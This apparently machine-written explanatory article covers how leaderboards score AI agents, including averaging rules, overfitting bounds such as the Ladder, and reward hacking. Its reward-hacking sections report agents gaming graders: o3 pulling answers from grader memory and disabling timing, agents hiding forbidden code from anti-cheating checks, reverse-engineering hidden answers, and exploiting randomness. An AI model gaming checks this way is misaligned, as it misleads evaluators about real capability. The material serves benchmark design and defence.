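# Scoring rules and reward hacking in leaderboard grading of AI agents

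## How an AI agent's work becomes a place on a leaderboard

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. This software, called the agent harness, consists of the tools, prompts, memory and limits around the model. Testing an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a leaderboard entry represents a specific combination of the two.

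Researchers compare agents by giving them all the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and ranking them by score. A grader, which is a program or sometimes a second language model acting as judge, assigns a number to each piece of finished work. An agent may produce dozens of pieces of work on dozens of tasks, but a leaderboard ranks each agent by one number. The scoring rule specifies the metric, penalties, rescaling and averaging used to get that number. Scoring rules differ enough between benchmarks to change which agent comes first.

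### One program, three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C each receive a program that simulates air flowing over a wing and takes 100 seconds to run. Their job is to make it faster without changing its results. This task closely resembles those in *Accelerate Bench*, where Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents 32 programs to speed up, most of them scientific.

The untouched program is the baseline. The organisers also have a reference solution, a version that an expert tuned by hand and that runs in 40 seconds. The agent edits the program, and each version it sends to the grader is a submission (on other benchmarks, a submission might be a file of predictions or a trained model). The grader times each submission and returns the result as a validation score, which the agent can see while it works. Competition organisers call this the public score. The grader also times each submission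 on other inputs to produce a hidden score, called the private score in competitions, which it doesn't return to the agent.

| Submission | Time on visible inputs | Time on hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 80 s | 82 s |
| A, second | malformed | malformed |
| A, third | 50 s | 64 s |
| A, last | 55 s | 58 s |
| B, only one | 60 s | 61 s |
| C, first | 45 s | 52 s |
| C, last | malformed | malformed |

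Malformed output is a submission the grader cannot read or accept, however good the work in it is. For example, C may have saved its final program under the wrong file name.

Seconds still have to become a score. A common way is to put the baseline at 0 and the reference solution at 1, which gives a normalised score:

normalised score = (100 − time) / (100 − 40)

A version that runs in 58 seconds scores 0.70, and one that beat the expert would score more than 1. Here is how the three agents do under three rules, each of which a sensible person might pick.

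| What counts | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.92 | C, A, B |
| Hidden score of the submission with the best validation score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | C, B, A |
| Hidden score of the last submission, malformed output = 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 | A, B, C |

The programs are the same in every row. C wrote the fastest program of the three on both sets of inputs, but its final version is broken, so C finishes first if an earlier good version can make up for that and last if it can't.

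### Where benchmark builders choose differently

Benchmarks differ in how much of the scoring they show the agent. Liu and colleagues let an agent call a public test repeatedly during an eight-hour run. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs (typically two), and reports whether the output is correct and how long it took, but it never exposes the checking code. A separate verifier then scores the final version on typically four inputs, which in most tasks are the public ones plus some the agent has never had. Other benchmarks return less. AIRS-Bench, a set of research tasks that *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes, withholds the true test score. Some expose far more. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the model could read the entire scoring function, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that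 evaluates frontier models.

The submission budget is the number of times an agent may have its work scored. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) had agents write game-playing programs, with separate budgets of 128 small matches against chosen opponents and 16 evaluations against the full field. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) allowed any number of test runs within the time limit but only one submission for the private evaluation.

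If an agent submits more than once, the leaderboard needs a rule for which submission counts. The game-playing contest kept each agent's highest official rating, so that an agent could keep experimenting without losing a strong version. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a leaderboard that also lists each agent's best, but requires a new leader to beat the old one by a minimum margin. Liu and colleagues score the last version, which is a harsh rule because later versions are often no better. In 31 version histories they followed, 70 steps led from one correct program to a different correct one, but only 36 of those made the program faster and only 26 set a new best. Under this rule, an agent has to notice when it has made its program worse and return to an earlier version.

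Agents fairly often submit malformed output. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on machine-learning competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview made a submission in 98.4% of attempts, but a valid one in only 82.8%. In the same harness, GPT-4o made a submission in 70.7% of attempts and a valid one in 54.9%. These agents had a free tool for checking validity but did not always use it.

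Benchmarks differ in how they score failed tasks. Liu and colleagues give a failed task 0, the same as a correct program that runs no faster than the baseline. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) averages speedups over solved tasks only and reports the success rate next to that average. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. The agent scored 59.4% with those runs counted as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Both figures are useful, because the lower one estimates what a user gets from a task picked at random, stoppages included, and the higher one estimates what the user gets when the run is allowed to finish.

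Rescaling varies just as much. Liu and colleagues report the share of the baseline's runtime that the agent saved, with no reference solution, so a program twice as fast as the baseline scores 0.5. *MLS-Bench* (2026), whose tasks ask agents to improve machine-learning methods, assigns 0 to the worst of several known methods and 0.5 to the best. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that GSO, another program-speedup benchmark, replaces the sliding scale with a count of how often an agent reaches at least 95% of a human programmer's speedup.

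The last step is to average the scores across tasks. Suppose the invented benchmark has a second task, on which A, B and C score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Under the last-submission rule, their means over the two tasks are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.40, so B ranks first despite leading on neither task. If the average excludes failed tasks, C leads with 0.8 because only its second score counts.

Rankings on real leaderboards also depend on how results are averaged. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads *Accelerate Bench* by mean share of runtime saved, with 67.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Opus is slightly ahead by geometric mean of speedups, at 3.94 times against 3.83, because that measure gives very large speedups more weight. AlgoTune, which also times programs, uses a harmonic mean, according to Epoch AI, which instead gives more weight to the tasks with the smallest speedups. Imajuku and colleagues give a starker example,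 using two summary numbers from a Japanese programming-contest site. One is the plain average of an entrant's performances, and the other is a rating that a single outstanding result can push up. OpenAI's o3 was well below the human average on the plain average (1,044 against 1,260) but slightly above it on the rating (1,456 against 1,414). Imajuku and colleagues recommend the plain average for AI systems, which seems right, since every system faces the same fixed set of problems.

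### Luck, overfitting and reward hacking

A high score can mislead in three separate ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The simplest is luck. If a program's running time wobbles by a few seconds, an agent that submits it fifty times and keeps the best time will look faster than it is. A real instance comes from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 day-long tasks whose builders audited agents' runs during development. One agent had to play the dungeon game NetHack. It removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variance gave it a better chance of a high score, and over 311 submissions its best score was 1,501 while its mean was 484. Some of that gap must reflect better and worse versions of its player, but a best-of-311 rule pays for luck as well. The remedy is to run the chosen submission again, several times, and average. (How fast the inflation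 grows with the number of tries is a question that theory can answer.)

An agent overfits to the validation set when its gains on the visible score come from that set's particular examples and vanish on new ones. In the invented task, A's third version may have overfit, since it took 50 seconds on the inputs A could test and 64 on the others. *EdgeBench* had an extreme case in a task to control a two-legged walker, where the grader at first used a single fixed episode. One run scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes. Running the grader again would not have helped, since the same episode would have given the same score. Detecting the overfitting required new episodes, so the builders switched to several hidden ones.

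Reward hacking means raising a score in ways that do not accomplish the intended task. The term comes from training, where a score serves as the model's reward, though METR notes that a model under evaluation receives no reward. METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. The code o3 submitted searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the grader needed to measure time. As a result, the code appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

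Testing on fresh inputs doesn't prevent this, because the trick works on any input, so someone has to repair the grader or read the code. On another *EdgeBench* task, an agent found that the anti-cheating checks skipped one folder, moved a forbidden implementation into it, and passed 82 of 84 hidden cases. It scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended route scored 0.121.

On a fluid-dynamics task, the *EdgeBench* grader returned the size of the error on each case. One agent treated those errors as equations and, over more than 400 submissions, solved for the hidden answers. A lookup table of those answers then scored a perfect 1.000, while the best attempt that used physics scored 0.165. This is extreme overfitting, and by any ordinary standard it is also reward hacking. Testing on new cases or reading the code would have exposed it. Coarser feedback or a strict limit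 on submissions would have made it much harder to do.

### From competitions to agents

The leaderboard format is older than AI agents. Kaggle, founded in 2010, hosts machine-learning competitions, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a typical one works. Entrants receive training data with the correct labels and test data without them. They submit predicted labels, get a score, try again, and appear on the leaderboard with their best result. But once entrants use the score to decide what to try next, their entries depend on the test data, and the score is no longer an unbiased estimate of how good the entries are.

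Kaggle splits the test data in two. One part is used for the public leaderboard while the competition runs. The other is used for the private leaderboard, which stays hidden until the end and determines the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often entrants may submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they see. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) puts the average difference between an entrant's public and private scores at roughly 5–10% of the range of public scores. That figure combines overfitting with ordinary differences between the two sets of data, and it hides some drastic changes in ranking, but it suggests that the arrangement works tolerably for human entrants.

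Chan and colleagues applied the format to agents in 2024, using 75 Kaggle competitions. They ranked agents against the private leaderboards because they had found that human entries sometimes overfit the public ones. Kaggle often allows up to five scored submissions a day, but their agents could check whether a submission was valid as often as they liked and never saw a score.

Agents strain the format in new ways. They have made 311 or 400 submissions in a single task, compared with a limit of five a day. They may also submit a program that runs alongside the grader and can switch off a clock, which a list of labels cannot do. An agent may be able to read the grader's code as well. METR found reward hacking by o3 more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on its HCAST software tasks, perhaps because o3 could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. METR also gives harder tasks and a different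 harness as possible reasons. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

Benchmark builders have responded by keeping the grader where agents can't access it. *EdgeBench* puts it in a separate container that the agent never enters, limits the number of submissions, enforces waiting times, and returns less detailed feedback. Its builders do not claim that these measures stop every attack.

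### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical analysis gives guarantees for any agent, as long as the assumptions hold. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reviews results showing that accurate scoring can require substantially more data once each query to a test set depends on earlier answers. These results mostly describe the worst case, and benchmarks can do better in practice. The same paper cites a study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. Such competition records show what entrants did with prizes at stake, though nearly all of those entrants were human.

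Experiments that vary the feedback can show cause and effect, at least on the tasks tested. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) replaced numerical scores with only "improved" or "did not improve", and the agent achieved comparable or identical results on all eight datasets. Re-scoring studies apply a new rule to old submissions, which isolates the rule's effect on scores but cannot show how the agents would have behaved if they had worked under that rule from the start.

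To measure reward hacking, some researchers build graders with deliberate loopholes and count how often agents use them. The resulting rate applies only to that set-up. Audits look for accidental loopholes. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) describes a customer-service task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Such an audit shows that a score can be wrong, but not whether any ranked agent benefited. Reports from real evaluations show that agents do exploit graders, but they are a poor guide to how often, because investigators count only the cases they catch.

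## Theory: how repeated submissions inflate a score

Leaderboard readers want to know a submission's true score, which is the average it would earn on endless new items from the same source. A validation score estimates this from a limited number of test items, so the two differ by chance. The gap tends to widen as an agent submits more often. How fast it widens depends on whether the agent uses earlier scores to choose its next submission.

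### Submissions fixed in advance

Suppose an agent writes k submissions before it sees any score, and the grader marks all of them on the same n items. Scores run from 0 to 1. For one submission, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the validation score misses the true score by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k submissions misses by that much is at most k times as large, a step that statisticians call the union bound. Blum and Hardt start from the combination of the two:

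P(some submission misses by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 items, a single submission's score falls within 4.3 percentage points of its true score at least 95% of the time. For all of 100 submissions to fall within the same margin of their true scores at least 95% of the time, the margin must be 6.4 points, and for 10,000 submissions it must be 8.0. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm.

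For example, an agent that guesses at random on 1,000 yes/no items has a true score of 50%, and its validation score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. If it submits 100 random lists of answers, the best should score about 54%, which is 2.5 standard errors above average. The agent's expected score on new items is still 50%.

The same arithmetic applies to a program whose running time varies randomly. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of k tries is roughly √(2 ln k) standard deviations better than the average (a slight overestimate for small k). Going from 100 tries to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. Real submissions usually inflate the best score less than blind guesses do, because versions of the same model make mostly the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. The versions also differ in quality, so the best score reflects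 some skill as well as luck.

### When earlier scores shape later submissions

Hoeffding's inequality covers only submissions that don't depend on the test items, so it no longer applies once an agent adjusts its submissions based on earlier scores.

On n yes/no items a score can take n + 1 values, so after k scores the agent could have seen any of (n + 1)^k score sequences, and it might submit something different after each. The union bound now has to cover all of those possible submissions. The possible error depends on the logarithm of their number, which is about k · log n, so it grows from about √(log k / n) to about √(k · log n / n).

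That would be harmless if nobody could get near the limit, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that does, and it requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 1,000 items, a kept list scores about 51.3% on average, so it has a 0.513 probability of being right on any one item. After 100 submissions, the agent has about 50 such lists. An item receives 25.6 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the right answer wins the vote on about 57% of items. With n items, each kept list has an advantage over chance of about 0.4/√n. When m lists vote, their combined advantage grows like m/√n, while the random spread of the votes grows only like √m. Since m is about half the number of submissions, k, the final score exceeds chance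 by an amount proportional to √(k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives a full proof for k up to n.

The agent can do even better by reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, since a list that is 48% right becomes 52% right. The table gives approximate gains over chance, in percentage points, on 1,000 yes/no items. Every entry has a true score of exactly 50%.

| Submissions | Best blind guess | 95% limit for submissions fixed in advance | Majority vote, with reversal |
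|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 29 |

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the attack at this size and reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions, which agrees with the last row.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used to compute the public leaderboard score. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The final list scored much better than chance on the public leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

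An agent that can choose its answer to each test item has even stronger options. The simplest is to change one answer at a time and check whether the score rises, which reveals all n answers in about n submissions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reviews methods that need only on the order of n/log n submissions.

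They also explain that the danger is smaller on many real tests because, when each item has m equally plausible answers, the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to m. Their best attack on ImageNet, an image-recognition test with 50,000 pictures and 1,000 categories, gained about 3% from 5,000 submissions by starting from a good model and guessing only among the likely categories for each picture. In practice, n is better read as the number of items the agent can't answer reliably, and m as the number of plausible answers left for each of them.

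Few agents will submit random lists, but an honest agent can do something similar by accident. If it tries many small changes, keeps those that raised the score and combines them, it is pooling lucky fluctuations along with real improvements. The theory gives the worst case, and ordinary work falls somewhere between the second column of the table and the fourth. (Competition records suggest that it usually falls nearer the second.)

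### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy rests on the observation that a leaderboard does not have to report an accurate score for every submission. It only has to be right about the best one so far. They define leaderboard error accordingly. Write L(t) for the number posted after submission t. Then

leaderboard error = the largest value, over all t, of |best true score among submissions 1 to t − L(t)|

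Their algorithm, the Ladder, has one setting, a step size η. When a submission arrives, the grader computes its validation score. If the score beats the posted number by more than η, the leaderboard posts the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old number. (Blum and Hardt write all this in terms of loss, where lower is better.)

With a step of 0.02, a first submission that scores 0.613 appears as 0.62. A second that scores 0.631 falls short of the 0.64 needed to change the displayed score, so the agent sees 0.62 again and can't tell whether it came close or failed completely. A third that scores 0.648 exceeds that threshold and appears as 0.64.

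The proof uses the same counting argument as before. We model the agent as a fixed rule that chooses the next submission from past feedback, and represent its possible histories as a tree that branches wherever the feedback could differ. The tree depends on the rule and not on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for the submission at each node, and the union bound extends it to all nodes at once. The remaining step is to count the nodes.

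With ordinary feedback, there are up to (n + 1)^k possible feedback histories. Under the Ladder, the posted score can only go up, and only about 1/η times. Listing when each rise happened and the new score is enough to describe any history, because the feedback repeats at every other point. Blum and Hardt show that (1/η + 2) · log(4k/η) bits are enough for this description.

With that count, the union bound gives an error of about √(log(k/η) / (ηn)) from chance, and the step itself adds up to η. A smaller step allows more rises and so reveals more about the test items, while a larger one makes the leaderboard coarser. The two sources of error balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The guaranteed leaderboard error is of the same order, so it again depends on the number of submissions k only through a logarithm, however the agent uses its feedback.

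Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even for submissions fixed in advance, because n items may not be enough to tell which of k submissions is best if it is only very slightly better than the rest.

The Ladder is consistent with earlier hardness results because it gives no estimate for a submission that fails to set a clear record. Those results apply to methods that must estimate every submission. They show that, under a standard assumption about what computers can do efficiently, no practical method of this kind can give accurate estimates for more than about n² submissions if each may depend on earlier answers.

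The Ladder may also help explain why heavily used tests have remained reliable. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, uses "leaderboard principle" for the assumption that a researcher cares only whether a model beat the previous best. Researchers who behave that way are unknowingly applying something like the Ladder.

Organisers rarely know a good step size in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that calculates it from the data. It compares the new submission with the current best item by item, takes the standard deviation of the differences, and divides by √n. If a new submission corrects 25 of 1,000 answers and spoils 15, it gains 1 percentage point. The step is about 0.6 points, so the leaderboard shows the new score. If it corrects 205 and spoils 195, it also gains 1 point, but the step is 2 points and the leaderboard does not change. This is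 equivalent to a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the test assumes submissions are chosen independently of the data and does not correct for being run many times.

They tried this version on 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The recomputed leaderboards barely changed, with two entries changing places in the private top ten and three in the public top ten. These changes were within the noise, since the top public entry differed significantly from only two of the other nine when tested on the private data. This is good evidence that the Ladder would not have spoiled the ranking, but weak evidence that it protects against overfitting, because the competition had little overfitting to begin with and the teams had worked with Kaggle's usual feedback.

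### Weaknesses and repairs

The Ladder's guarantee applies to one account. Zheng extends the theorem to a participant with M accounts and gets an error of order (M · log k / n)^(1/3), which grows with the cube root of M. A participant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, so the Ladder works no better than an ordinary leaderboard. An operator who runs twenty copies of an agent is in the same position as a participant with twenty accounts if each copy has its own submission budget and the copies share their scores.

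Zheng also broke the version of the Ladder that sets its own step. The attack starts from a list with equal numbers of yes and no answers and swaps one yes with one no in each submission. Because each swap changes two answers, the step is about 1.4 items. A swap that corrects both answers gains two items, so it always shows up on the leaderboard. The fixed-step Ladder isn't vulnerable to this attack. Zheng shows that it can be simplified to posting the best score so far, rounded, because the rounding makes a separate margin unnecessary.

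Hiding scores and posting only exact ranks doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker with two accounts can submit lists that differ in one answer, see which account ranks higher, and work up to a perfect score one answer at a time.

Small test sets are a more ordinary problem. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues studied biomedical contests, where data can be scarce. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements that had no real relation to the outcome, and split the cases about equally between training, the public leaderboard and final scoring.

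Their attack submits a model for each measurement alone and keeps the last one to improve the score on the Ladder. It then tries adding each remaining measurement to that model, again keeps the last one to improve the score, and repeats. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the error on the public leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, when the error on new data should have been near 1. This does not contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, which covers only bounded scores and would guarantee almost nothing with about 40 public cases anyway.

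One proposed defence is to add randomness to the posted score. The leaderboard draws random resamples of the test items, with replacement, and posts the average score over those resamples. With ten resamples, the attacker had trouble finding which submission caused the last rise, but with 1,000 the average was so precise that the attack still worked. An attacker can also average out the randomness by submitting the same model many times, so organisers have to reject duplicates or cap submissions as well.

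Hardt's version, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the current best and to any score it posts. With the right amount of noise, replacing any single test item hardly changes the probability of any particular feedback. This property is called differential privacy, and it limits how far an agent can fit its submissions to those particular items. The guaranteed error improves from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), again apart from logarithms. For a leaderboard error of one percentage point, the formulas give these test-set sizes when constants and logarithms are left out:

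| Result | Error shrinks like | Items for a one-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, guarantee | n^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Shaky Ladder, guarantee | n^(−2/5) | 100,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

These sizes are useful for comparing the methods, but not for planning a benchmark. With its constants and logarithm restored, Zheng's formula requires more than ten million items to cover 100 submissions. Real leaderboards probably need far fewer, since Zheng knew of no attack that comes near the guarantee's limit.

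Hardt showed that improving on n^(−1/3) requires noise, because no method can beat that bound if the scores it posts stay close to the actual validation scores. Against the plain Ladder, the majority vote soon stalls because random lists stop setting records. But an attacker who already knows some of the answers can deliberately get those wrong at first and correct a few at a time, so that each new random list has a fair chance of setting a record.

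In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the vote. On a 1,000-item test, that is about 9.5 percentage points of accuracy, which would hide most of the differences between neighbouring leaderboard entries. It remained unknown whether any method could reach the lower bound, but Hardt proved that closing the gap would also mean progress on the harder problem of estimating every submission's score.

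These guarantees all assume a leaderboard with a single score. Many benchmarks for language models publish several scores, and readers weight them differently. A submission may be unremarkable on average and still set a record for someone who cares mostly about mathematics. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* proves that the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows like log k. Once the number of criteria is proportional to log k, even a leaderboard that posts only the leader's name needs a test set that grows like √k, the same rate as when every score is reported.

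The same paper tested an attack on data from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two models, and the final entry was a majority vote of the rules that the feedback favoured. In one condition, the leaderboard posted only new records for the average score. In the other, it posted the full profile of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every criterion. The final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials with the average alone and 95.2% with full profiles.

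Requiring a margin helped, as the Ladder's logic predicts. On one benchmark, a margin of half a point cut these false winners from 56.0% to 8.4% with the average, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with full profiles. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, so they show that the weakness exists, but not that ordinary developers run into it.

### Rounding and submission caps

Kaggle limits submissions and rounds scores to five decimal places, but the rounding gives almost no protection. The majority vote requires only knowing which lists did better than chance, and Blum and Hardt prove that it works whenever the posted scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. Rounding to five decimals would begin to interfere only with more than ten billion items. On 1,000 items, 1/√n is about three percentage points, so the attack still works if the leaderboard rounds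 to a tenth of a point, or even to a whole point.

Much coarser rounding helps against blind guessing. If scores move in steps of ten points, nearly every random list of answers is posted as 50%. But an attacker who knows some answers can adjust a list until its score is at the boundary between two posted values. The posted score then shows whether each new guess falls above or below that boundary. Posting only the best score prevents most of this, because each boundary is useful only until the best score passes it.

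*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) compared several such defences in a simulation with 8,000 queries against 200 items. Releasing every score produced an average overfitting gap of 3.24, about twice the paper's threshold for a valid score. Drawing a fresh subsample for each query reduced it to 1.37, and rounding also kept it below the threshold. The Ladder and releasing a single score at the end each reduced the gap to zero.

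A submission cap limits k directly, but under full feedback it would have to be severe. To keep the majority vote from gaining more than about one point, an organiser could allow only about one submission per 1,000 yes/no items. A cap of five submissions a day allows about 450 over three months, enough for the attack to gain about 11 points on 3,600 such items, the size of the public set in the photo-quality competition. Caps on that scale therefore slow worst-case overfitting but don't prevent it, and competitors mostly avoid it because they are trying to build good models.

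Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that caps also stop honest participants from improving their work. They suggest that an organiser who now allows 3 submissions might safely allow 30 or 300 with the Ladder or their blurred version. They give these figures as an illustration and recommend running trial attacks on the actual data to find a sensible number.

Less feedback can make the guarantees strong enough to use. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested the one-bit Ladder on agents and calculated error bounds for 50 submissions, 5,000 validation items and at most seven improvements. With 95% confidence, the first improvement's validation score is within 2.4 points of its true score, and the seventh's is within 4.7 points.

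The simplest protection is to choose the final submissions before scoring them on data that gave developers no feedback. The bound for submissions fixed in advance then applies again, so 100 finalists tested on 1,000 hidden items should all score within 6.4 points of their true scores. A hidden set provides this protection only once. If organisers publish the hidden scores and reuse the items in the next round, developers will build their next agents with those scores in mind, and the hidden set becomes another validation set.

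### What the theory takes for granted

Every guarantee here assumes that the score is the agent's only source of information about the hidden answers. The *EdgeBench* agent that worked out the fluid-dynamics answers met this condition. The theory explains its success, because a separate error for every case gives an agent far more information than one overall score.

The theory does not cover an agent that can open the answer file. Such an agent needs only one submission to inflate its score, so submission caps, rounding rules and the Ladder do not prevent this.

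The proofs also assume that the test items are drawn independently from the population of interest. Two hundred slight variations on ten problems may carry little more information than the ten problems alone. *EdgeBench* tested its two-legged walker on one fixed episode, so n was effectively 1, and no rule for releasing scores could have made the estimate reliable.

The true score in these theorems is only the average that the same grader would give on new items. By that measure, o3's program that returned the grader's own answer would have a leaderboard error close to zero.

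## Theory: what penalties and rescaling reward

Even if a grader could measure every submission's true score exactly, so that luck and overfitting played no part, the ranking would still depend on how the scoring rule combines raw scores from different tasks and what score it gives submissions the grader cannot read.

### Linear rescaling and the weight of a task

The normalised score for the wing-simulation program came from linear rescaling, which puts the baseline at 0 and the reference solution at 1. The general formula is

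z = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here s is the agent's raw score, f the baseline's and h the reference solution's. The formula also works when lower raw scores are better, because both differences then change sign. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi et al., 2026) turns published papers into research tasks for agents. In one task, which is to estimate the weather from partial observations, the starting solution has an error of 1.786 and the target is 1.156. A reimplementation of the source paper's method had an error of 1.390, so its normalised score is (1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786), or about 0.63.

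Linear rescaling never changes the order of agents on a single task. For agents A and B,

z_A − z_B = (s_A − s_B) / (h − f)

so whichever agent has the better raw score also has the better normalised score, as long as the reference beats the baseline. But the gap between them depends on the span, h − f. When a leaderboard averages several tasks, each raw point on a task counts in proportion to 1/(h − f), and a task with a narrow span gets a large weight. Usually nobody chose that weight. It follows from how good the baseline and the reference happened to be.

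This can reverse a ranking. In the following example, A is far ahead on task 1 and B is slightly ahead on task 2.

| | Baseline | Reference | A, raw | B, raw | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Task 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean | | | | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

B leads by 0.55 to 0.45. If the organisers replace the reference on task 2 with a perfect score of 1.00, B's normalised score on that task falls to 0.30 and its mean falls to 0.40. A then leads with 0.45, although neither agent has done anything different. The lead passes from B to A when the reference rises above 0.975.

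A narrow span also magnifies noise. If task 2 measures accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 1.2 percentage points (less if they tend to miss the same items). Dividing by a span of 0.05 raises this to 0.25, and averaging over two tasks halves it to 0.12, which is more than B's lead of 0.10.

The choice of reference therefore matters even when no agent comes near it. Wang and colleagues base their targets on a performance bound or an idealised solution, such as one with information the agent lacks, so a target may be unattainable. If they had used the paper's method as the reference in the weather task, the span would have shrunk from 0.630 to 0.396 and the task would have had 1.6 times the weight. An agent with an error of 1.30 would have scored 1.23 instead of 0.77.

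The baseline can change too. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to tune the settings of machine-learning experiments. In the main version, each run gets about 10% of the original training budget, while the reference is the result that the original paper or code repository reported. The benchmark measures the baseline separately for each training budget, so a score of 0.3 can represent different amounts of improvement at 10% of the budget and at the full budget.

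Some benchmarks divide by the reference score without subtracting the baseline. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the difference between an agent's score and the best known score as a fraction of the best known score, which is s/h − 1. On the invented tasks, the ratio s/h gives A 0.90 and 0.95, and B 0.50 and 0.98, so A wins easily. The ratio gives A nearly full credit on task 2 for only matching the baseline.

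Ratios also depend on how the organisers express the result. B's accuracy of 0.93 is 98% of the reference's 0.95. Expressed as error rates, the same results are 0.07 for B and 0.05 for the reference. Huai and colleagues, who report a ratio as a secondary measure, invert it when lower is better, which would give B only 71%. Linear rescaling gives B 0.60 with either accuracy or error rates.

### Two remedies for narrow spans

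Huai and colleagues limit every normalised score to the range from −1 to 1, so that tasks with a small gap between baseline and reference have less influence. With 30 tasks, no single task can then move an agent's average by more than 2/30, or 0.067. But the limits don't change a task's weight when its scores already fall within that range. In the reversal example, every normalised score is between 0 and 1, so B would still win with the narrow reference.

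*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) directly reduces the weight of tasks with a small gap between the baseline and the reference. If the gap is at least 0.10, the benchmark divides the raw gain by it as usual. If the gap is smaller, it uses the raw gain, limited to between −0.10 and 0.10. This works, but scores jump at the threshold. A raw gain of 0.05 is worth 0.50 when the gap is 0.10 but only 0.05 when the gap is 0.09. Since the baseline is another model's measured result, remeasuring it could shift the gap slightly and change a task's contribution tenfold.

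### Work that beats the reference

Wang and colleagues' formula has no upper limit, so an agent scores 2 if it improves on the baseline by twice as much as the reference does. This gives full credit for exceptional work, but one such result can dominate an average. An agent with scores of 3 and 0 has a mean of 1.5 and beats an agent with 0.9 on both tasks. If the rule caps scores at 1, the first agent's mean falls to 0.5 and it loses. Caps therefore favour consistency, and they also remove the reward for improving a solution once it has matched the reference. Wang and colleagues leave task scores uncapped but summarise each model by its median score, so a few high scores cannot dominate.

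Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, use a curve that levels off. Their agents propose something like a chip layout or a database configuration, see only how well it performed, and try again until their submission budget runs out. The reference is the result of a standard numerical optimiser with the same starting data and budget. If x is the linear normalised score, the rule gives 0.6x up to the reference and

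1 − 0.4 · exp(−1.5 · (x − 1))

above it. The constants make the two parts meet smoothly at 0.6. Better work always scores higher, but each further step adds less.

| Linear score | Limited to −1 to 1 | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | cannot occur |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 |

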